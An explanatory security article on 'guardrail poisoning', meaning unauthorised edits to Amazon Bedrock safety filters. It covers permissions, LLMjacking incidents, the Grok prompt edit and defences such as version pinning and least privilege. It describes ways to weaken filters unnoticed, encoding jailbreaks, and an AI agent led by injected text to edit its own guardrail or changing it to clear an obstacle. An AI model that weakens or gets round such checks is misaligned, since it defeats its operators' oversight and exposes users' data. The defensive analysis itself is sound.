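# Guardrail poisoning: unauthorised changes to safety filters in managed LLM services

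## What a guardrail is and who can change it

A managed LLM service runs large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a cloud provider's machines for paying customers. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet and receives the model's answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one such service, Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft and Google sell others. All three companies also supply filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and customers can adjust these filters to suit their applications. AWS calls a stored set of filters on Bedrock a guardrail.

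A guardrail is a group of settings in the customer's cloud account, similar to the rules of a spam filter. It is separate from the model it protects, which also learns in training to refuse some requests. Anyone with the right permission can change the guardrail's settings without altering the model or writing a clever prompt. Guardrail poisoning is an unauthorised change to these settings that makes the guardrail protect less or block what it should let through. The risk depends largely on who holds the permission, and on Bedrock that can easily be more people and programs than the customer intended.

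### The path of one request

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on Bedrock and does not want it to give investment advice (the example comes from AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). A customer asks which shares to buy. The bank's application passes the question to Bedrock, and in the same request it names a model and the identifier and version of a guardrail. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* gives the steps that follow:

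1. Bedrock checks the question against all of the guardrail's filters in parallel, to save time.
2. If a filter finds a violation, the customer sees a message that the bank wrote beforehand, and Bedrock discards the model's run. The bank pays for the check but not for the model.
3. If the question passes, Bedrock checks the model's answer against the guardrail as well.
4. If the answer breaks a rule, Bedrock either replaces it with a prepared message or masks the sensitive details. Otherwise the answer reaches the application unmodified.

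Even a working guardrail does not check all text. Bedrock does not filter the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and a developer can submit only part of a prompt for checking, leaving out earlier conversation or search results.

Several applications can use the same guardrail. A company can also run text through a guardrail without calling a Bedrock model, for instance to filter text going to or from a model it hosts elsewhere. One edit may therefore affect products whose developers don't know about each other.

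The guardrail itself can combine six kinds of filter:

- Content filters detect hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to override an application's instructions), with an adjustable strength for each.
- Denied topics are subjects that the customer defines, such as investment advice.
- Word filters match exact words or phrases, such as profanity or the names of competitors.
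- Sensitive-information filters block or mask personal data, using statistical detection or a text pattern that the customer writes.
- Grounding checks catch answers that depart from the source documents or do not address the user's question.
- Automated reasoning checks test an answer against a set of logical rules.

A single request can edit all of this, according to AWS's reference page for the *UpdateGuardrail* operation. An editor can set a content filter's strength separately for prompts and responses, so they can leave the input check at full strength and turn the output check down. The same request can redefine a denied topic, shorten a word list, switch off personal data masking or move the threshold for a grounding check. It also sets the message that users see when the guardrail blocks something.

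According to AWS's *Modify your guardrail*, anyone editing a guardrail has to restate the settings they want to keep as well as those they want to change. An administrator who adjusts one filter and forgets to restate the denied topics could therefore remove them by accident. The resulting configuration might look the same as one produced by sabotage, so an investigator would have to find out who made the change and whether anyone had approved it.

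Customers cannot edit the models that power the filters. AWS maintains these models and updates them automatically, so a guardrail's behaviour can change slightly even when its configuration has not. For this reason, AWS tells customers to keep testing their guardrails.

Bedrock also distinguishes between a guardrail's working draft and its numbered versions. Updates always go to the draft. A version is a fixed snapshot of the draft, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* recommends using one for live applications. An edit therefore affects only the requests that name the draft until someone publishes a new version and points an application at it.

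A newer Bedrock operation, InvokeGuardrailChecks, does not use a stored guardrail. AWS's *Set up permissions* describes it as "resourceless". AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reported that on 29 November 2026 AWS announced a limited preview of two checks that use the operation to assess a message against the earlier conversation. Without a stored guardrail, an attacker has nothing to poison in the sense used here. The application supplies the context and decides what to do with the result, so an attacker would presumably target the application.

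### Using a guardrail and editing one

Cloud providers separate the interface for configuring a service, called the control plane, from the interface for using it, called the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Bedrock has a separate network address for each plane, listed in AWS's *API reference overview*. The bank's chatbot needs only the data plane, where it sends prompts and receives answers. Requests to create, edit or delete guardrails go to the control plane.

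Identity and access management (IAM) controls who may do what on either one. An administrator attaches policies to an identity, which may be a person's account or a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task). Each policy states which actions the identity may take, on which resources and under what conditions. Applying a guardrail and updating it are separate actions. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, classes the right to apply a guardrail as "Read" access and the rights to update or delete one as "Write" access. A chatbot can therefore pass every message through a guardrail without being able to change it.

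Customers do not always separate permission to use a guardrail from permission to change it, and AWS's own samples make the two easy to confuse. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* contains two policy statements. One lets an identity run models and apply a single named guardrail. The other lets it create, update and delete any guardrail, but AWS introduces it as the statement to add "for your role to use guardrails". A developer who takes "use" in its ordinary sense could easily give the chatbot's own role permission to edit guardrails.

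The ready-made policies that AWS publishes, so that customers need not write their own, raise the same problem on a larger scale. AmazonBedrockFullAccess allows every Bedrock action on every resource, as its name suggests. Despite its name, AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, last edited on 9 April 2026, includes the rights to update and delete any guardrail, alongside the right to run models. AWS's summary of the policy mentions creating resources, deleting them and running models, but not editing guardrails. The policy does not let its holder redirect the logging of prompts and answers, or change the settings that enforce a guardrail across a whole account.

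Many customers get the AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess policy by default when they create an API key, a secret string that a program uses to prove its identity. When someone creates a long-term key in the Bedrock console, AWS sets up a new IAM user for it and attaches the policy automatically, according to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys*. The key can last from one day to indefinitely, and the one in AWS's sample log entry is valid for 36,500 days, or about a century. The keys work on the control plane as well as the data plane, according to AWS's *API keys reference*. So unless someone narrows its permissions, a key that a developer made to try out a chatbot can also rewrite every guardrail in the account, including the one in front of that chatbot.

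The default policy makes sense for someone exploring Bedrock for the first time, who will probably want a key that can create and adjust a guardrail. The danger comes when the same key is used in a live application. AWS strongly recommends using these keys only for exploration, and advises customers to replace the default policy with a narrower one if it grants more than they need. Short-term keys expire within 12 hours, which limits the damage from a leak, but they have the permissions of whoever created them, so one made by an administrator can still edit guardrails until it expires.

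### What counts as poisoning

People most often confuse guardrail poisoning with jailbreaking. *Guardrail Jailbreak*, by 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, defines a guardrail jailbreak as an attack that works purely through prompts, with no access to outside systems. 0DIN uses "guardrails" to mean the model's built-in safety mechanisms, but the same method works against separate filters. For example, a user might disguise a forbidden question in an encoding that the model can decode but the filter does not recognise. This bypasses the filter without changing the customer's settings, and the next attempt may need a new disguise.

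Poisoning a guardrail requires access to the cloud account but no skill with prompts. Once the filter is weak enough, any user of the application can get a forbidden question past it in plain words. Poisoning can also be combined with jailbreaking. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends output filters, the prompt-attack filter and denied topics against encoded text. These are all guardrail settings, so an intruder with update rights can turn them off and then use a jailbreak that the settings used to block.

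Poisoning a guardrail does not remove the model's own refusals. A model trained to decline requests for help with a weapon may still decline them after someone has switched off the violence filter. The loss is likely to be worse for rules that only the customer cares about, because the guardrail may be the only thing enforcing them. Without it, a general-purpose model is unlikely to avoid discussing shares or naming a competitor, and it may repeat a home address from a document if a user asks for it.

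Training-data poisoning changes the model. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), from the research group FAR.AI, describes how an attacker might publish innocent-looking text with harmful instructions hidden in it, hoping that a developer will collect it from the web and train on it. The resulting behaviour may appear only when a certain keyword or date triggers it. Removing it means finding it and retraining the model, whereas an administrator who knows the correct settings can reverse a guardrail edit with another edit. In principle, an attacker could also poison the training data of the models that power a filter. On Bedrock, those models belong to AWS, and a customer's update rights do not cover them.

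Deleting a guardrail or leaving it off a request is simpler than weakening it, and also leaves the request unprotected. Deletion requires the right to delete guardrails, and the deleted guardrail disappears from the account's list. A weakened guardrail keeps its name and identifier, and applications continue to call it, so someone glancing at the account would see nothing missing. Leaving the guardrail off a request requires no editing rights and affects only the caller's own request. The customer can prevent this by setting up IAM to refuse requests that do not name an approved guardrail.

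Security companies do not all classify these changes the same way. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, a detection rule from the security software vendor Elastic, groups deletion with weakening and calls them the "cloud control-plane equivalent of disabling a security tool". This grouping is sensible for someone monitoring logs, since both changes need an urgent response, but it is less useful for estimating how long a change might go unnoticed.

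Unauthorised changes to guardrails also have no agreed name. Eli Shparaga of the security company XM Cyber, writing in The Hacker News in March 2026, used "guardrail degradation" for one of eight attack paths in Bedrock. The origin of "guardrail poisoning" is unclear, and the phrase has had at least one other meaning. A commentator applied it to Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. A researcher had found a flaw that would have let an attacker rewrite Lilli's instructions in the application's database. Those instructions told the model how to behave and were not a separate filter in a cloud account.

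"Poisoning" covers changes that weaken a filter as well as changes that make it stricter. "Degradation" is arguably more exact for a weakened filter, but it fits badly for a stricter one. If an intruder adds the word "account" to the bank's word filter, for example, the chatbot will refuse a large share of ordinary questions, which breaks the service.

### Who could make the change

An outsider usually starts with stolen credentials, such as a key that a developer left in public code. The policy attached to the key determines what the thief can do. A key that can only run models and apply one guardrail doesn't let the thief edit anything, but a long-term key with the default policy lets the thief run models and edit guardrails. Thieves who only want to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking, have little reason to edit the guardrail, since they can leave it off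 their own requests. Poisoning is more useful to someone who wants to affect other people's requests. The bank's chatbot might start to disclose personal details that it used to mask, or an accomplice might use the public website to ask it questions that the guardrail would once have blocked. Cancelling the key doesn't undo the edit, which stays in place until someone restores the guardrail.

An insider doesn't need to steal access, because an administrator or developer may already hold update rights for good reasons and can use them to weaken a control that colleagues and customers rely on. The motive could be sabotage, but it could just as well be impatience. For example, a developer whose product keeps blocking harmless questions might lower a filter's strength the night before a demonstration and never raise it again. Both count as poisoning if nobody with authority approved the change,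 and both look much like routine maintenance in the logs. Elastic advises checking which identity made any such change and whether it was approved, which requires the organisation to keep a record of its approvals.

Software can also have more rights than it needs. The bank's chatbot only has to run a model and apply a guardrail. If its role also carries AmazonBedrockFullAccess, an attacker who takes over the application gets access to everything else in Bedrock. Prowler, which makes a tool for checking cloud settings, rates this arrangement as high severity in *IAM role does not have AmazonBedrockFullAccess managed policy attached* and lists changes to guardrails and logging among the consequences. Talking to the chatbot would not normally be enough to exploit this access. If the application only forwards prompts and returns answers, users cannot reach the control plane through it, so an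 attacker must first steal the role's credentials or run code inside the application.

AI agents weaken that protection. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, some of which may be able to send commands to the cloud account. If the agent's role includes update rights, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or document could lead it to edit the guardrail. The attacker needs only the ability to put text where the agent will read it, and gains whatever the agent's role allows. The agent might also change the guardrail by mistake while trying to clear an obstacle to its task.

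A deployment pipeline, the automated system that moves approved code and settings into the live service, is the hardest of these to strip of update rights, because it may need them to deploy guardrail changes. Tools such as Pulumi let a company define its guardrails in files, alongside the rest of its infrastructure, and the pipeline applies whatever the files contain. An attacker who can alter the files or the pipeline needs no cloud credentials of their own, because the pipeline makes the change by the usual route and under its usual identity. If the attacker has altered the files, comparing the approved configuration with the live one will reveal no drift, because the two still match. The company would have to catch the change by reviewing the files or by testing whether the guardrail still blocks what it should.

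## 2024 and 2025: stolen cloud accounts and unauthorised changes in practice

An outsider needs stolen access to poison a guardrail. Since at least 2024, thieves have been breaking into cloud accounts that run language models, and security companies have published detailed reports on several of these intrusions. Most of the intruders wanted free use of expensive models. The reports focus on stolen keys and contain very little about guardrails, so it is often unclear whether the victim had one.

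### Free models at the victim's expense

The term LLMjacking dates from May 2024, when Brucato (2024) described in *LLMjacking* an attack that researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig had observed. The attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and found cloud credentials there. They used these to try to run Anthropic's Claude models at the owner's expense. Their script could test a credential against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. They apparently planned to resell access through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards buyers' requests without revealing the stolen credentials.

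Brucato estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case. The estimate uses AWS's limit of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute for Claude 2 and a price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, midway between the input and output prices. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. An attacker who reached the limit in four AWS regions around the clock would cost the victim $46,080 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for the newer, more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

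Brucato does not mention a guardrail. The attackers did check whether Bedrock was set to log prompts and answers. In May they only looked at the setting, but by September Sysdig had seen intruders delete the logging configuration. CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity, still recorded that someone had run a model, but the prompts were lost. Other intruders tried to switch on models that the account's owner had never enabled.

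The intruders made these unauthorised changes to a cloud account's AI settings through the control plane, which they would also have to use to edit a guardrail. But permission to delete a logging configuration does not include permission to update a guardrail, although a broad policy such as AmazonBedrockFullAccess grants both.

Some thieves had a reason to dislike content filters. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed were for role-play, and Torkura (2024), in *Demystifying Amazon Bedrock LLMJacking Attacks*, mentions a criminal group earning about $1 million a year from sex chatbots running on stolen access. A strict guardrail would block much of this, but a thief can usually leave it off, so the remaining obstacle is the model's own training. One script that Sysdig recovered retried whenever Claude refused.

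Similar thefts continued. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a campaign, identified in November 2024, in which an intruder used stolen keys to run Bedrock models and tried to hijack models in several AWS environments. AWS publishes its own catalogue, which it warns is incomplete, of techniques its incident responders have seen when investigating break-ins. The entry on Bedrock abuse, *Resource Hijacking*, dates from October 2024 and was last revised in May 2025. It advises customers to look for requests to run models and, in some cases, requests for a higher usage limit, but does not mention changes to guardrails. The entry also covers accounts where nobody had set up a generative AI application before the break-in, and these would probably have no guardrail to poison.

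### Storm-2139 and the Azure filters

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used stolen customer keys to make sexual images of celebrities and other banned content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft first sued on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Two months later, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said members of the network broke into customers' accounts, "altered the capabilities of these services" and resold access.

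Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, describes how the group got round filters that were in place. It does not allege that the group edited customers' filters, though that phrase could easily be read that way. It describes a program for requesting images and a proxy that sent the requests to Azure with stolen keys. The program also helped its users find requests that the filters would let through. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way.

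According to the complaint, customers can adjust those filters separately for prompts and answers, by type of content and by severity, but only customers Microsoft has approved get full control. The stolen API keys were for data-plane requests, such as asking a model for an image, while creating resources and deploying models go through the control plane. On that description, a thief with one of these keys could send requests through a customer's filters but could not change them. A similar theft on Bedrock, where API keys work on both planes, could also expose the guardrail to changes.

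This does not rule out wider access. Microsoft did not know how the defendants had obtained all of the keys, and its complaint does not always specify what access the other stolen customer credentials gave. Still, Microsoft believes the abuse would have continued beyond September 2024 if it had not cancelled and replaced the credentials, a step that would not have undone an edit to the filters.

### Administrator access in under ten minutes

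The November 2025 intrusion went much further. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs it from the victim's CloudTrail records. On 28 November, an intruder found an access key in public cloud storage that also held reference documents for AI models. The key gave only restricted rights on Bedrock, but it allowed the intruder to change the code of small programs that ran in the account, one of which had administrator rights.

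Within eight minutes of taking the key, the intruder had used that program to get an administrator's credentials. Three minutes later they created their own administrator user. They used 19 identities in all, which made them harder to track and lock out. Brucato and Clark think the intruder relied on language models throughout, partly because of the speed and partly because of certain mistakes. For example, the code referred to an Anthropic software repository that does not exist, and the intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were digits in ascending or descending order.

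The intruder confirmed that prompt logging was already off, then ran Bedrock models 13 times over about 50 minutes. They also started a powerful machine for training models, which cost $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. They lost access 1 hour and 51 minutes after the theft.

For about 100 of those minutes, the intruder had administrator rights and could presumably have rewritten or deleted any guardrail in the account, unless an organisation-level rule forbade it. Brucato and Clark do not mention guardrails, so the victim may have had none, or one that the intruder ignored. They report that the intruder looked up Bedrock resources including models, agents, document collections and logging settings, but list no guardrails. This fits an intruder who wanted computing power and had no interest in what the victim's own users could ask.

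Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, comes closest to claiming that attackers tamper with guardrails. Nuth, who runs cloud product marketing at the security company Tenable, lists "guardrail removal" among the ways attackers abuse Bedrock. He writes that they strip the guardrails and then use the unrestricted model for fraud, social engineering or adult content, but he names no victim and gives no date or source. His only case study is the November 2025 intrusion, and his account is less precise than the original. For example, he says the attacker created backdoors that would produce new Bedrock credentials, whereas Brucato and Clark found a script for one and concluded that the intruder never deployed it.

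The pattern is plausible. If an account rejects any request that does not name an approved guardrail, a thief can't leave the guardrail off and so has a reason to weaken it. But Nuth's article is better read as a warning that this could happen than as evidence that it has.

*AI in the Crosshairs*, by Verma and Bharti, describes a demonstration by the security company Trend Micro in which an intruder with update rights rewrote the message that users see when a guardrail blocks something, so that the message itself became harmful. The researchers built the target for the demonstration, which the article calls a "custom-crafted example". They gave lead developers update rights in the live account to recalibrate the guardrail for each new version of the model, and they set the application to adopt new guardrail versions automatically. The chat application in the video used the guardrail's working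 draft, so it lacked the protection of a fixed version. AWS reviewed the scenario and agreed with Trend Micro that it depended on customers' mistakes, not on a flaw in Bedrock.

### An unauthorised edit at xAI

The closest documented insider case happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involved a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each user's message. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Users noticed, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the problem ended after a few hours.

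Two days later, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for changes to the prompt, and whoever made this one had got round it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced most of the statement, in which xAI promised three things:

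- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The second promise implies that an employee was responsible, but xAI did not name anyone, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out. It also did not explain how the person had such wide access. According to The Decoder, xAI had blamed a similar change to Grok three months earlier, in February, on a former OpenAI employee. In both cases the public has only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. xAI kept its promise to publish, at least for a time, since Willison (2025) linked to a new set of prompt changes on GitHub in July. The other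 two promises are harder to check from outside.

A system prompt instructs the model, whereas a guardrail filters text separately. xAI was also running its own product rather than renting a model from a cloud provider. But system prompts and guardrails are both stored settings, and one edit to either reaches every user whose requests depend on it. xAI's review process did not prevent the change because it could be bypassed. A company that reviews its guardrail changes has the same problem if its developers can also edit the guardrail directly.

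The comparison with Grok is less helpful for judging how quickly anyone would notice a weakened guardrail. People noticed the change to Grok because its replies raised a strange subject unprompted. A chatbot with a weakened guardrail would mostly answer as before, and would differ only when a request or an answer contained something the filter used to stop. If a bank's chatbot stopped masking home addresses, for example, customers would have no reason to suspect it until one of them saw another person's address.

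Publishing a system prompt may help the public catch a political instruction, but publishing a guardrail's settings would show an attacker which words and subjects it covers. The extra checks on employees are a better model for guardrails.

### Early warnings and confirmed cases

*Safeguarding AWS AI Services* (Shea, 2024), published in August 2024, lists sensitive permissions compiled at the security company Sonrai, including the rights to apply, update and delete a Bedrock guardrail. Shea warned that someone with update rights could weaken security measures or create loopholes, and that deleting a guardrail could leave a model without necessary limits. The list cites no incident involving any of these three permissions.

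Shea lists applying a guardrail as a right to "set or modify boundaries", but the permission only gives a chatbot the read access it needs to use its guardrail. An administrator who took the list literally and removed the permission would break the chatbot's protection, or the chatbot itself.

In October 2024, Torkura, a co-founder of the security company Mitigant, recommended that customers watch for configuration changes on Bedrock, such as new models, prompts and applications. He conceded that this "might not be directly relevant to the currently reported attacks" but thought it could catch later variants. He also recommended guardrails as a defence against LLMjacking, because their filters might block a thief's prompts and draw attention to them. This defence works only if the thief's requests have to pass through the guardrail.

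None of these incident reports, court filings and lists confirms that an attacker has changed a guardrail in a real customer's account. Elastic says an adversary could weaken a guardrail but names no case. The strongest evidence for the threat is still indirect. At least one intruder, in November 2025, had ample rights to make such a change, and Trend Micro's demonstration shows what the change could do.

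No case has been confirmed, probably in part because most of the known intruders wanted to run models for themselves and had no need to alter anyone else's guardrails. Victims may also overlook such changes. LLMjacking can produce an enormous bill, which gives the victim a reason to investigate, but a guardrail edit may cost nothing. A company that found one would not necessarily tell the public. Even a detailed report can leave the question open if it is about something else, as Brucato and Clark's is.

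## 2025: requiring an approved guardrail on each request

The thieves who ran models on stolen Bedrock accounts in 2024 could usually ignore any guardrail, because the caller decided whether a request used one. A careless developer could also leave it out. On 18 March 2025, AWS gave administrators a way to require a specific guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). It added a condition key, bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier, which lets an access policy check which guardrail a request names. If the policy requires one guardrail and the request names another, or none, Bedrock refuses the request.

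Requiring an approved guardrail on each request makes the guardrail harder to avoid but does not stop anyone from editing it. A weakened guardrail keeps its identifier, so a request that names it still meets the requirement. The requirement protects the guardrail's contents only if the policy also specifies a numbered version, which later edits cannot alter.

### How the check works

The sample policy in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* has three statements. One allows a role to run models if the request specifies the approved guardrail. Another denies the same action if the request specifies anything else. The third lets the role apply the guardrail.

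The explicit denial matters because permissions from different policies add up. Without it, a role that also had AmazonBedrockFullAccess could run models with no guardrail. An explicit denial overrides every other permission the role holds. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* gives a shorter sample policy without the denial, but that version is enough only if the role has no other permission to run models.

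Two days after the announcement, たかくに (2025), a consultant at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, tested the key in *Amazon Bedrock のモデル実行に Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の利用を強制する IAM 条件キーが登場しました*. The test used a guardrail that blocked one made-up word and a user whose policy required that guardrail. When the user asked why the sky is blue without naming the guardrail, Bedrock refused to run the model. When the request named version 1 of the guardrail, the model answered. When the made-up word was added to the question, the user received the guardrail's preset refusal. The test did not include a request that named a different guardrail.

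The key covers four operations for sending prompts to a model. InvokeModel and Converse return the whole answer at once, while InvokeModelWithResponseStream and ConverseStream return it in pieces as the model generates it. According to AWS's list of Bedrock permissions, the two Converse operations depend on the same permissions as the two Invoke operations, so an administrator doesn't need a separate rule for each operation.

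The InvokeModel permission also covers two-way streaming and background requests. AWS does not list the right to apply a guardrail among the permissions for either, so a policy that requires a guardrail would probably block both altogether.

### Requests that escape the check

AWS lists limitations that prevent the key from applying a company's rules across "all AI interactions", although the March 2025 announcement presents it as a way to do so.

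A caller can name the approved guardrail but mark only the harmless parts of a prompt for checking. The guardrail still checks the model's whole answer, so output filters matter more when the company doesn't trust the caller.

Agents and knowledge bases (collections of documents that a model can search) can send several requests to a model on the user's behalf, and some of those requests don't name the guardrail. If the user's role requires a guardrail, Bedrock refuses those requests and the feature breaks. AWS therefore advises customers to use a separate role for these features.

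That second role does not have the guardrail requirement, so an agent depends on the guardrail in its stored settings. Those settings can point to the working draft or a numbered version, according to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*. Anyone who can update the agent may therefore be able to change its filter without editing the guardrail itself. For this reason, AWS tells customers to limit who can create and update agents.

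Batch jobs, which run a model on many prompts at once, have their own permission, and AWS does not list the key for it. AWS denies batch jobs by name in a sample policy meant to stop a role from running models directly. An administrator who relies on the key would be wise to deny them too.

### Which copy of the guardrail the policy requires

A policy can identify the guardrail in several ways, and small differences in wording determine whether an edit to the guardrail reaches users. The table shows the main forms in AWS's samples.

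| What the policy names | Requests that Bedrock accepts | Can an edit to the draft reach users? |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail and version 1 | Only requests for version 1 | No |
| The guardrail, with no version | Only requests for the working draft | Yes |
| The guardrail and any numbered version | Requests for any published version | Only after someone publishes the edit and an application adopts the new version |
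| The guardrail and any copy of it | Requests for the draft or any version | Yes, in applications that use the draft |

A policy can also list several approved pairs of guardrail and version, which suits a role that serves more than one product.

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. If an administrator enters the guardrail's name without a version, the policy accepts only the working draft, not every version as the administrator might expect. The working draft is the only copy an editor can change, so the policy would require every request to use the copy most exposed to poisoning.

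An automated check may not catch this mistake. *IAM role inline policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes a useful test for policies that let a role run models without requiring any guardrail. The test looks for a condition such as the guardrail identifier, so a policy that requires the draft would presumably pass.

A company can set a looser requirement for many accounts at once with a service control policy, which limits what identities in those accounts can do regardless of their own permissions. AWS's sample policy blocks direct model requests that don't specify a guardrail, but it accepts any guardrail the caller chooses. Someone with permission to create guardrails could therefore make one that filters almost nothing and specify it in their requests. AWS kept the sample general so it could cover a large group of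 accounts, and suggests adding stricter policies in individual accounts. In 2026, AWS let organisations apply a chosen guardrail centrally, whatever the caller requests.

### One edit, three applications

Suppose the bank has a single guardrail that masks home addresses and blocks investment advice. An administrator has published it as version 1, and the working draft still has the same settings. Three applications use it:

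- A staff assistant answers employees' questions about customer files. Its requests name the working draft.
- The public chatbot names version 1 because its developers chose to. Its access policy doesn't require any guardrail.
- A mortgage assistant also names version 1, and its access policy refuses anything else.

An intruder steals credentials that can only update guardrails. They turn off address masking and remove investment advice from the denied topics. Both changes go to the draft, the only copy these credentials can alter.

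Employees who use the staff assistant start to see customers' home addresses in full. If they ask which shares to buy, the assistant may now tell them. Most of its answers haven't changed, so the employees may not notice that anything is wrong.

Customers of the public chatbot are unaffected. To reach them, the intruder would need control of the chatbot's code or settings, where the developers keep the version number. The intruder could then switch the chatbot to the weakened draft or remove the guardrail from its requests, and the access policy would allow either. Neither change would require permission to publish a new version. But that permission alone would be enough if the chatbot adopted new versions automatically, as the application in Trend Micro's demonstration did.

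Mortgage customers are also unaffected, and this application is harder to attack. If the intruder changed only its settings, Bedrock would refuse every request, and the bank would soon notice. To avoid detection, the intruder would also need the right to edit the access policy, or a way to run the application under a less restricted role. Either would normally require permissions outside Bedrock.

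Deletion could disrupt all three. According to AWS's *DeleteGuardrail*, the operation can remove either one version or the whole guardrail with all its versions. AWS's *Delete a version of a guardrail* tells customers to detach a version from anything that depends on it first, "to avoid errors". The public chatbot and the mortgage assistant would therefore probably fail, which would at least be easy to notice.

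A developer under pressure to get the public chatbot working again could remove the guardrail from its requests and forget to put it back. This wouldn't work for the mortgage assistant, because its policy would block requests without the approved guardrail. If the intruder had deleted the whole guardrail, the bank would have to build a new one and update the mortgage assistant's policy with the new identifier.

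### How live applications end up using the draft

A developer could easily repeat the staff assistant's mistake and carry the draft into a live product, because some gateways use it by default or in sample configurations. Many companies put a gateway between their applications and the models to manage traffic in one place. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway feature that uses the draft unless the customer enters a version number, although MuleSoft recommends a numbered version for live use. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for another gateway, also uses the draft. The documentation for agentgateway recommends the draft for development and a specific version for production.

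The condition key can't correct this for a gateway such as MuleSoft's, which checks text through ApplyGuardrail, a separate operation that does not run a model. AWS does not list the key for that operation. An administrator can limit the gateway to one guardrail but can't use the key to require version 1, so the gateway's own settings determine the version.

MuleSoft's feature also has a "fail open" setting, which lets messages through unchecked when a guardrail check fails or times out. The setting is off by default, so the gateway rejects messages it cannot check. If someone deleted the guardrail behind a gateway with this setting on, users might receive unchecked answers without seeing any errors.

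Looking up the guardrail can also mislead an administrator. If the lookup doesn't specify a version, Bedrock returns the draft's settings, according to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*. These may be stricter or weaker than the settings applied to customers' messages. At the bank, an administrator checking what protected the public chatbot would have to ask for version 1.

### Dividing the rights

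AWS says guardrail versions "are not considered resources" and have no Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the identifier access policies use for a resource. A policy on a guardrail therefore applies to all of its versions. The bank can't let a junior administrator delete old version 3 without also letting them delete live version 1 and the guardrail itself. Prompts stored in Bedrock, by contrast, have a separate ARN for each version.

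The bank can still grant separate permissions for updating a guardrail's draft, publishing a version and deleting the guardrail, although AWS's sample statement for managing guardrails grants all three together. One team could edit the draft and another could publish it, and hardly anyone needs permission to delete guardrails.

Under this division, someone can still edit the draft between its approval and its publication, and the new version will include the edit. AWS's *Create a version of a guardrail* shows that a request to publish a version contains the guardrail's identifier and an optional description, but none of the filter settings. Bedrock publishes whatever is in the draft when it receives the request. The publisher should therefore compare the new version with the approved settings before any application uses it.

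The bank could also keep two guardrails, one for experiments and one for live use, and let developers edit only the first. Access policies can refer to each one by its identifier or by a tag, which is a label that the customer attaches to a resource. If the bank uses tags, it must also control who can change them, because a developer who could relabel the live guardrail as experimental could then edit it.

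Keeping the live guardrail in a separate cloud account creates a stronger barrier. This was not possible when AWS introduced the condition key, because accounts could not yet share guardrails. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* explains that a guardrail's owner can now share it with other accounts in the same organisation. The owner can let them apply the guardrail and read its settings, but sharing can't give them the right to edit or delete it.

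With that arrangement, an intruder with administrator rights in the application's account, like the one in November 2025, could not edit the guardrail without also getting into the owner's account. They might still remove the access policy that required the application to use the guardrail. A service control policy could prevent that if its administrators work from somewhere the intruder can't reach.

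### Least privilege and reviewed changes

This follows the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. The bank's applications don't need the right to update guardrails, so they don't get it. Elastic recommends that only a small set of administrator roles be able to update or delete guardrails. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each task, so that nobody accidentally changes a guardrail while doing something else.

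Permissions also need regular review. AWS points out that policies that list forbidden actions may not block new operations, such as Converse, which was released after customers had written their rules. It also warns against removing every permission that nobody has used lately, since some exist for emergencies.

Under separation of duties, whoever proposes a change can't also approve it. AWS advises operators to configure guardrails only through an authorised deployment pipeline, which prevents untracked changes. If the company defines its guardrails in files, a colleague can review each edit before the pipeline applies it. AWS CloudFormation, which builds cloud resources from template files, can also publish guardrail versions this way. The company then has a record of who proposed and who approved each change, which it can use to look for drift.

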